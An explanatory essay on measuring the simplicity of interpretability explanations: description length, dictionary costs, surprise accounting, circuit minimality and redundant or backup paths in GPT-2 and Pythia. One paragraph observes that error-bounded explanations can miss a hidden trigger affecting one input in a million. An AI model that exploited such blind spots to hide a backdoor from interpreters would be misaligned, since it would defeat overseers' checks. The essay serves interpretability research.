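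Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that parsimony is hard to apply because it isn't always clear what counts as an entity, and a very complicated object counts the same as a simple one. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the shortest program may be useless to a reader who has to run it before learning anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss the virtue of *local decodability*, the ability to consult a small part of an explanation without unpacking the rest, which trades off against compression. They consider it an open question how interpretability researchers should measure simplicity. We can calculate conciseness, but only after choosing a language.

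### The choice of primitives

The primitive set of a language is the list of basic operations it allows at a fixed cost. Suppose each operation costs one unit, constants are free, and we can reuse a result once we have computed it. In a Boolean language with AND, OR and NOT, we can write XOR as

(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*),

which takes four operations. In an arithmetic language with addition, subtraction, multiplication and a test for equality, we can write it as "*a* + *b* = 1", which takes two.

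We can also translate each explanation into the other language. To express "*a* + *b* = 1" in Boolean terms, we work out the binary digits of the sum. The twos digit is *a* AND *b*. The ones digit is (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT the twos digit, which brings the count to four operations. A fifth checks that the ones digit is 1 and the twos digit is 0. To express the Boolean formula in arithmetic, we replace *a* AND *b* with *ab*, NOT *x* with 1 − *x*, and *a* OR *b* with *a* + *b* − *ab*. This gives (*a* + *b* − *ab*)(1 − *ab*), which also takes five operations.

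| Explanation | Boolean language | Arithmetic language |
|---|---|---|
| (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*) | 4 | 5 |
| *a* + *b* = 1 | 5 | 2 |

Each explanation is shorter than the other in its own language, but in a language with XOR as a primitive, an explanation with a single operation is shorter than both.

A network may not use either of them. Here is a small one that computes XOR:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)
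*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)
output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

On binary inputs, *h*₁ holds the sum and *h*₂ holds *a* AND *b*. Suppose both inputs are 1. If we read the network as the Boolean formula, with *h*₁ as *a* OR *b*, setting *h*₂ to 0 should change the output to 1, but the actual output is 2. If we read it as "*a* + *b* = 1", with *h*₁ as the sum, setting *h*₁ to 1 should change the output to 1, but the actual output is −1, because *h*₂ is computed from the inputs, not from *h*₁.

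We could take weighted sums and ReLU as the primitives, since the network is built from them. That guarantees an exact description, but for a large network the guaranteed description is just the list of weights, which is long.

The choice of language matters less when an explanation uses the same operation many times. If XOR occurs in 1,000 places, we can define it once in the Boolean language with four operations and then refer to that definition each time. The total is 1,004 units, compared with 1,000 in a language that has XOR built in. The invariance theorem generalizes this to other languages. However, defining a new primitive always adds some length, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often we expect to use it.

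### What a dictionary costs

A sparse autoencoder learns its primitives, the features in its dictionary, from data. In the two-part code of *Interpretability as Compression*, the sender lists the active features and their strengths for each token (a word or piece of a word). The sender also transmits the decoder, which holds the dictionary and turns such lists back into approximate activations. The list takes at most about

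L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary.

For one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, an autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time, needs 1,405 bits per token if each active feature's strength takes 7 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the autoencoder loses some information. At the opposite extreme, the dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. The published figure for this case is 13,993 bits, but that seems to come from multiplying the bits for the feature's strength by the bits that identify the feature. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits, less than the raw activations take. The objection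 to this dictionary is its size, since the number of entries has over 600 digits.

*Interpretability as Compression* leaves the decoder out of these sums because its length is fixed, while the lists of active features grow with the amount of text. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active on a typical token. Each active feature takes 8 bits for its strength and 14 for its index, so a token takes 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. A dictionary with 65,536 features needs 16 bits for each index. If it reaches the same accuracy with 40 active features, a token takes 40 × 24 = 960 bits, which is 140 fewer.

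But each added feature is a list of 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. Together the added features take about 302 million bits, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter total only after about 2.2 million tokens. A researcher applying MDL to the same network would therefore choose the smaller dictionary with a million tokens of data and the larger one with ten million.

More recent work includes the dictionary in the count. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the bits needed to record which features are active, their values, the remaining error at a fixed level of distortion, and the dictionary, whose bits are spread over the tokens that use it. The list of active features takes the most bits, and grouping features into blocks can shorten it. In the illustrative calculation, listing 50 active features takes 700 bits. If active features always came in fixed pairs, listing 25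 pairs at 13 bits each would take 325. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, block codes took fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder across the dictionary sizes and sparsity levels tested. The shortest codes used blocks of two to four features.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training penalty for each dictionary entry, equal to the entry's largest coefficient anywhere in the data. An unused entry adds no penalty, so the method discourages introducing new primitives.

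Counting bits can also give a different answer from counting active features. Suppose the activations contain two directions, A and B, each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one feature for each direction, or it can have three features that never occur together, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both at once. The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features on average. But if A and B are independent, it needs about 0.95 bits per token to specify which features are on, compared with 0.94 for the two-feature dictionary. If A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, the three-feature dictionary needs only 0.60 bits, while the two-feature dictionary still needs 0.94.

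The preferred dictionary thus depends on how often A and B occur together in the text, even though the network's weights could be the same in both cases. It also depends on encoding each feature separately, because a code that exploited the correlation would need exactly the same number of bits for either dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* encodes features separately because people should be able to understand each one without keeping track of the others. The paper calls this requirement *independent additivity*. It is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it is based on what readers need rather than on how the network works.

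The best evidence that short codes give sensible features comes from an experiment on images of handwritten digits. Researchers trained autoencoders of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and picked the one with the shortest code. Its features look like pen strokes, while those of sparser autoencoders resembled whole digits and those of denser ones resembled small fragments. This is a good reason to prefer description length to sparsity when choosing a dictionary. But the autoencoders encoded the images themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the shortest code recovers the variables that a network uses.

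### Parts, wiring and interpretation

Dictionaries of this kind usually cover the activations at one place in a network. Gauderis and colleagues define a length for a whole decomposition, which they call the *compositional description length*. It has two terms:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

M is the decomposed network and I is its interpretation. The representation term L_rep covers the parts of M and their wiring, and the interpretation term L_int covers how these relate to human concepts. We can calculate L_rep from the network, but L_int varies between readers.

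Their worked example is a linear classifier that turns 64 inputs into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. As a single box, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits. The original decomposition takes 1,824 bits. It passes the first 32 inputs through a bottleneck of four numbers, which feeds an animal head and a colour head, and the colour head also receives the other 32 inputs. Cutting the wire from the bottleneck to the colour head reduces the total to 1,744 bits, and the function stays the same if that wire carried nothing that mattered for colour.

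Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than which description is shorter. That is right for the last step, which removes eight weights and a wire without adding anything. The comparison with the single box is less secure, because at 1 bit per weight the single box would take 304 bits and the final decomposition 344, reversing the order.

We can shorten the description further than they do. Because the classifier is linear, we can multiply the bottleneck and the animal head into one map from 32 inputs to two scores. This leaves 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, or 1,136 bits if 8 bits per weight are still enough. The new description computes the same function and is much shorter, but it omits the bottleneck, which was a real stage in the computation. The strict definition of a *refinement* rules this out, since every part of the original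 must correspond to something in the new description that computes the same thing. Gauderis and colleagues note that some methods, such as attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another and the output), require only that the whole function match. Those methods would allow the merger.

The proven results are fairly modest. One is that the compositional description length is never less than the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, because anyone who has the parts, the wiring and the rules of interpretation can derive the explanation from them. In the general theory, such inequalities hold only up to a constant. Since the compositional description length is an upper bound, it can fall from 2,096 to 1,744 while the length of the shortest statement stays the same.

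Gauderis and colleagues also prove a *parsimony criterion*: a refinement reduces the total length or keeps it the same exactly when it saves at least as much on representation as it adds to interpretation. This follows directly from the definition. Cutting the wire in the example saves 80 bits on representation, so it meets the criterion unless interpreting the parts takes more than 80 extra bits. A corollary is that if a researcher's code always gives shorter lengths to decompositions that are easier to interpret, any compression will satisfy the criterion. The corollary is true, but they acknowledge that the code in their own example doesn't meet its condition.

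The expectation that short decompositions will be understandable rests on the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, a conjecture from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has implicit explanatory knowledge. None of the formal results depend on this conjecture. Gauderis and colleagues also borrow a theorem that deep networks of manageable size can approximate any efficiently computable function by combining many small functions of a few variables each. The theorem makes it plausible that the wiring diagram needn't be enormous, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network works this way.

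Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation whose unfaithfulness stays within a limit, which they apply to each part as well as to the output. *Interpretability as Compression* similarly compares only autoencoders within a chosen tolerance. Errors below the limit then have no effect on which explanation is chosen. If the limit is on average error, an explanation can ignore a hidden trigger that affects one input in a million. The ordinary two-part code does little better, because it can list the exception instead of describing the mechanism behind the trigger. Locating one exception among a million outputs takes about 20 bits, probably fewer than describing the mechanism would take. A limit on the worst error would exclude an explanation that ignores the trigger, but someone would still have to find the trigger.

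### Surprise accounting

In the methods so far, a shorter description can replace the network's structure with a simpler one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, developed a way to count the length of an explanation while keeping the network fixed. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces this count with a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the connections. Both halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations, and the problem is to explain why.

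The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation. The first is the number of bits for the coincidences the explanation describes, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the behaviour using the explanation.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Behaviour given the explanation (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
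| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so specifying them all takes 256 bits. The final gate could have been AND, so specifying that it is OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE then takes only about 0.42 bits. The pattern of NOT gates relates fifteen pairs of connections in the two halves, which takes 1 bit per pair to specify and makes the halves somewhat likely to disagree. Finally, specifying that each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other takes 7 more bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is TRUE on every input and the final OR gate always gives TRUE.

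If we took the 256 outputs as the data and let the hypothesis be any circuit, ordinary MDL would instead choose a circuit that always outputs TRUE. If the language requires gates, *x* OR NOT *x* will do, where *x* is any one of the inputs. This takes very few bits and makes no errors, but it doesn't explain the original circuit. Changing one gate in the original circuit can make some outputs FALSE. The 23-bit explanation lets us work out which, whereas the constant circuit still predicts TRUE for all of them.

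The third row of the table shows a risk of searching by length. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and shortens the total by less than a tenth of a bit. If it had taken one more bit to state, it would have lengthened the total and looked like a mistake, even though the final explanation depends on it.

The figures also assume that whoever built the circuit chose every gate by a coin flip. If nine in ten such circuits ended in an OR gate, noticing the OR would count as about 0.15 bits instead of 1. In this example, we know that the designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half to negate it. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The amount of optimisation is much harder to estimate for a trained network.

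ARC proposed this method as an alternative to formal proof. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others had written proofs that a small transformer reaches at least a certain accuracy. A proof that checks every input gives the tightest bound but is very long, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. Between these extremes, the researchers could write shorter proofs of a given bound when they understood more of the network's structure. But a proof has to bound every possible interaction between the network's parts, including irrelevant ones, and ARC doubts that this can work for large networks.

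In ARC's heuristic explanations, we instead assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. For example, if one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another, we assume that no third neuron cancels the signal. Training can produce such cancellation, so a low total surprise is only as reliable as the search for hidden structure. ARC accepts that these conclusions are open to revision. It has since reorganised much of its work around the *matching sampling principle*, which Hilton presents in *Low probability estimation* as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability.

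### Activations, parameters and the computational graph

These counts measure different objects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of its parameters, and of the computation it carries out on an input. Sparse autoencoders give short descriptions of activations. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method aims at a short description of parameters by splitting a language model's weights into components, only a few of which should matter on any given input. They say the ultimate goal is a short description of the computational graph, including the nonlinear steps.

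A short code for a network's activations can leave out how the network computes them. In the two-path network, the code is the same whether each path computes AND separately or path two copies path one.

A short code for parameters has to distinguish those two cases, because the weights differ, but it can fail in other ways. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition in which a researcher invents a separate component for every training input, with weights chosen to reproduce the network's output on that input. One last component makes the sum equal the network's actual weights. Only one component matters on each input, so the description of any single run is very short. But the components are a lookup table of the training data and reveal nothing about how the network works. If the count included the definition of every component, the description would be long, as it is for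 the dictionary with an entry for every text. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this decomposition by requiring that removing any combination of supposedly unimportant components leave the output intact.

Even an accurate list of parameters doesn't determine what a network computes. Suppose a unit adds its two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, and subtracts 1. If it then applies ReLU, it computes *a* AND *b*. If it squares the result instead, it outputs 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and 0 when they differ. The parameters are the same in both cases, and so is the length of any code for them.

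In a real network we know which nonlinearity each unit applies, but many components may feed the same unit, and their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. With ReLU, the unit above outputs 0 when it receives either input alone and 1 when it receives both. A description that lists "a component that reads *a*" and "a component that reads *b*" omits that they combine as AND. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the length of the parameters as a proxy for the length of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and list finding one as an open problem.

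## Checking whether other circuits are as short

Counting the bits in one explanation doesn't tell a researcher how many other explanations are about as short. How many there are affects how much confidence the shortest one deserves, even if nobody disputes its length.

### What a lead in bits is worth

Suppose two circuits reproduce a network's outputs equally well, and one takes 5 bits fewer to describe. In a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, in favour of the shorter circuit. It has 97% of the total weight. But if there are 100 such rivals, each 5 bits longer than the shortest circuit, their combined weight is 100/32 of its own, and its share falls to

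1 / (1 + 100/32) ≈ 24%.

A circuit that is 5 bits shorter than each of 100 rivals is 32 times as probable as any one of them, but there is a 76% chance that one of the rivals is right. To have a 95% chance of being right, it would need to be about 11 bits shorter than each rival.

Near ties are easy to produce by padding. In a graph of 1,024 edges, a circuit of 10 edges has 1,014 neighbours that consist of the same circuit plus one more edge. Naming the extra edge takes 10 bits, so each neighbour has 1/1,024 of the original's weight. If the extra edge never makes the circuit match the network less well, the neighbours together weigh almost as much as the original, yet few people would call them rival explanations. So a researcher has to look for near ties and then work out which of them give different explanations of the network.

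### Every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, we can test every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with multi-layer perceptrons they had trained to compute logic gates. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. For every possible circuit, they deleted the neurons and connections outside it and ran the rest on the XOR inputs. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

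They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. For each neuron, they listed the gates that fit its activations, given how they had read the neurons before it. Often more than one gate fits. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count only 0 as false, and AND if we count both 0 and 1 as false. These choices multiply from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. If one of these were the shortest and all the others were equally long, it would have to be about 20 bits shorter than the others to have 95% of the weight.

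Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each candidate by activation patching, checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms on this network but found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each algorithm, so the causal test didn't choose between the two. ("Minimal" here settles which of several nested mappings to count. It doesn't mean that the mapping uses the fewest neurons.)

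As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because, in these runs, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components. The circuits they skipped are the large ones, which matter least when looking for the shortest.

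Training on several tasks together had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and didn't change significantly after that. They had expected a fall, because a network with more to do should use its activations more efficiently. A language model is far larger than these networks and has far more to do, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

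Incomplete training doesn't seem to explain the surplus. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit and left the number of circuits about the same. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000 because each circuit had many more of them.

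They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They enumerated circuits only in the final part, from the first three-unit layer onwards, and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. This is good evidence that ties occur with real images, but weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network. The earlier layers may also have nearly finished separating the digits, leaving the last layers a task easy enough for many circuits to do.

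All of these circuits are valid in the sense that they give the right outputs on their own. The two-path AND network has both paths, but either one alone would pass the same test. The 85 XOR circuits come in every size, so fewer than 85 tie for shortest.

Still, Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In the language we used to count bits for the two-path network, a gate takes 11 bits, so the simplicity prior would favour the explanation with one gate fewer by about 2,000 to 1, though those odds come entirely from the prior.

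### Forms of minimality

Researchers can't list every circuit in a larger network, so they usually start from the whole network, remove parts as long as the behaviour remains, and call the result minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal".

Their example is a network with six parts whose outputs feed a final XOR. Given inputs *a* and *b*, part 1 outputs *b*, parts 2 and 3 both output *a*, parts 4 and 5 both output *a* XOR *b*, and part 6 always outputs 0. Equal signals cancel in an XOR, so the network outputs *b*. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its parts' outputs is also *b* on every input.

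| Form of minimality | What a faithful circuit needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

In the circuit with parts 1, 2 and 3, if we remove part 1, the other two cancel and the output is 0. If we remove only part 2 or only part 3, the output is *a* XOR *b*. So we can't remove any part on its own, but we can remove parts 2 and 3 together, because part 1 gives *b* by itself.

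On this network, a search that removes one part at a time ends with five parts when one would be enough. It can remove part 6, which is always 0, but removing any of the other five parts then breaks the circuit, whatever order we try.

This happens because adding a part can break a faithful circuit. Part 1 works alone, but parts 1 and 2 together give *a* XOR *b*. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness *monotonic* if adding parts can never make a faithful circuit fail it, and prove that with such a test, a single pass of removals ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Under some technical conditions, a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to match the network over a whole range of inputs and for every value the removed parts could take.

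A subset-minimal circuit may not be the shortest circuit, or the only one of its length. Parts 2 and 4 form a subset-minimal circuit, but another circuit needs only one part. Three other two-part circuits are also subset-minimal, because we can replace part 2 with part 3, part 4 with part 5, or both.

The shortest circuit is a poor account of how this network works, because it suggests that only part 1 matters. If we delete part 2 from the whole network, nothing cancels part 3, and the output is wrong whenever *a* is 1. Deleting any other part except part 6 also makes some outputs wrong.

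### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Suppose someone has found a faithful circuit of 10 attention heads in a model with 144, and wants to know whether it is the smallest. If the test is monotonic, they only need to check every group of nine heads. There are about 57 trillion such groups, and testing them all would take about 1,800 years at a thousand tests per second.

A cleverer method might skip most of these groups, but there is good reason to think no method is fast in every case. Hadad and colleagues relate the problem to *blocking sets*. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the two-path network, the two paths form a blocking set, and the final OR is a blocking set by itself. The smallest groups with a member from each set are path one with the OR and path two with the OR. These are also the two smallest circuits,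 and they are the same size.

If the test is monotonic, finding a smallest circuit is equivalent to finding a smallest group that has a member in every blocking set. This is the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

Finding the smallest circuit is just as hard, because we can turn any hitting-set problem into a circuit problem. Given a list of sets, we build a network with one unit for each item, and each of these units always outputs 1. Each set gets an OR gate that reads the units for its items, and a final AND combines all the OR gates. If we may remove only the item units, the network still outputs 1 exactly when the remaining units include a member of every set. So anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could also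 solve every hitting-set problem quickly.

The worst cases may not be typical, and modern solvers often handle hitting-set problems well. Hadad and colleagues used one on small image-recognition networks, after collecting blocking sets of up to three parts. Every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest group that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, a circuit found by removing parts one at a time met this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass the same test. Other circuits of the same size might also pass. To check, a researcher could exclude the circuit already found and run the solver again.

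A circuit can also be short because it was tested less strictly. On MNIST, the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by testing sample inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them matched the network throughout a small neighbourhood of those inputs. When the researchers required proof of a match throughout the neighbourhood, the average rose to 15.8 neurons, and the search took about ten minutes instead of less than a second. It therefore means little that one circuit is a few neurons shorter than another unless both passed the same test.

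### Seventy-five circuits from the Pythia models

A network could contain many circuits of similar length and still have one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this view. It studied five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the models a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band in Pythia's training text, and a fifth, the control, drew from all four bands. The researchers used a program called ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all. ACDC goes through the edges of the computational graph one at a time, replaces what each edge carries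 with the value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the edge if the output barely changes.

The circuits had very different edges but worked about equally well. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. A circuit from one extraction was almost exactly as accurate on the test data for another extraction from the same band as on its own. Across conditions, circuits from the largest model averaged 88% accuracy on their own data and 86% on the rest.

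The edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions form a strict core. Alone, this core recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But adding the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core also contains the heads one would expect to do the copying. In the largest model, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as the later head in an induction circuit does.

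Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the comparison between conditions as *transfer efficiency*. They add a circuit's other edges to the strict core and divide the average gain in accuracy on other conditions by the gain on the circuit's own condition. The result ranges from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. (They describe the added edges as unique to one condition. But the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the figure seems to cover every edge outside the core.)

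High transfer efficiency would mean little if the method couldn't detect separate mechanisms. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model has to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and their transfer efficiency was about −6%.

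They also found that the usual way of testing circuits can hide such differences. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, while *edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. If a circuit has 10 edges, each from a different component with 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation runs it with 1,000 edges. Two circuits that select different edges from the same components become identical under source-level evaluation, so it can't reveal a tie between them. Source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest.

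Some results fit less well with full interchangeability. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92% accuracy on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher bands reached only 72% on lower-frequency words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the lower-frequency circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. Circuits also did slightly better on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set the removed edges to zero instead of using values from a corrupted prompt, but this harsher test left the three largest models close to chance, where an advantage would be hard to detect.

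A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and for the shared core, but not for circuit size. The evidence still comes from one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the text at once, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would look the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test for differences between features inside a component, and they estimate that the transfer test could miss an advantage of one or two percentage points.

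### Rivals and variants

Two circuits are variants of one explanation if they predict the same result for every intervention that matters to the researcher. They are rivals if the result of one of those interventions would support one circuit over the other.

Some ties disappear when we rewrite them. In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. One formula is

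(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*).

Another is

NOT ((*a* AND *b*) OR NOT (*a* OR *b*)),

which is the first one rewritten using De Morgan's laws. Its mappings use the same neurons, with true and false swapped. The remaining two formulas compute XOR in the same way and then combine the result with *a* OR *b* once more, which can't change it. They assign roles to more neurons, but the four algorithms are really one algorithm with an optional extra step.

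Grouping variants of the same explanation can change which explanation has the most weight when circuits are nearly tied in length. In the example with 100 rivals, if 99 of them are variants of the shortest circuit, its group has (1 + 99/32) / (1 + 100/32), or about 99%, of the weight. If all 100 are variants of one other explanation, that explanation has about 76%, even though every version of it is longer than the shortest circuit. The number of versions depends partly on the description language, so a lead that comes from having many versions is no more secure than one that comes from being a few bits shorter.

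The two smallest circuits in the two-path network are rivals by this definition, since they predict different effects from deleting path one. Transfer tests wouldn't reveal this, because both circuits give the right output on every input and so would transfer perfectly to any test data. The same would be true of two circuits that sorted lists by different algorithms. The two routes in the positive control compute different functions, so the control shows that the procedure can detect specialised mechanisms but not that it can detect redundant ones. The Pythia results are therefore better evidence that the models don't have separate mechanisms for common and rare words than that they have only one copying mechanism.

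Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the extracted circuits. They patched the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the prompt the patch came from at least 94% of the time, nearly the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band. But patching worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the models represent the answer in the same format for every band, but it is weaker evidence about how they compute it.

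The researchers name three possible reasons for the variety of circuits: the search gives unstable results, several minimal subgraphs do the same job, or the model itself has several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two and are consistent with the third. If two pathways can each do the same job, or one takes over when the other fails, a one-at-a-time search may keep either of them. Testing whether a model has such pathways would require removing several circuits from it at once.

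## Testing for redundant and backup paths

A search that rewards short circuits removes redundant pathways by design. In the two-path network, where either of two identical paths is enough to compute AND, a circuit with one path takes 11 bits in the language we used earlier. Adding the second path and the final OR takes another 22 bits and corrects no errors on the intact network, so a length penalty always removes them. With ten identical paths, the search would still keep only one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute most of what circuits leave out to OR arrangements like this one. They add that incomplete methods give different circuits on different runs, as we would expect if only the search order determines which path survives.

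### The completeness test

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a test for missing paths. Let F(C) be the score of a circuit C when it does the task alone, and F(M) the score of the whole network M. The circuit is faithful if the two scores are close. It is complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set K of parts of the circuit, where C∖K is the circuit without those parts and M∖K is the network without them.

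For the two-path network, let F be the output when both inputs are 1, and let C be path one. F(C) and F(M) are both 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Now let K, the part we remove, be path one. The circuit is then empty and outputs 0, while the network still has path two and outputs 1, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. A circuit with both paths and the OR has a gap of 0 whatever we remove.

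Wang and colleagues needed a form of minimality that keeps the second path. They require only that, for each part, there is some set K of other parts such that removing the part matters once K is gone. The second path passes because removing it matters once the first path is gone. It would fail the test of local minimality, since removing it alone breaks nothing.

Each additional part doubles the number of sets K, so many researchers use a test that takes less compute. They remove the whole circuit from the network and check that the behaviour disappears. This test shows that path one alone is incomplete, because the network still answers 1 without it. But if the circuit is path one plus the final OR, removing it also cuts off path two, so the behaviour disappears even though the circuit is missing that path. The full test still detects the omission when K is path one.

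### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed their test while studying GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". They measured its performance by subtracting the wrong name's *logit* from the right name's. Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token and then converts to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56.

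They explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. They found the name movers with *path patching*, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes while holding the other heads at their ordinary values. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

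When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that had started to supply the answer. They picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like the originals, but the rest were mixed, including two that attended equally to both names. Two "negative" heads, which normally lower the score of the right name, also lowered it less than before, and one began to raise it.

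To check their tests, Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a naive one that has half as many heads and no backup or negative ones. The full circuit's score was 0.46 below the model's, while the naive circuit's differed by only 0.1, so the naive circuit was the better choice by faithfulness and size alone. But when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, from the model and both circuits, the full circuit stayed close to the model and the naive circuit did much worse.

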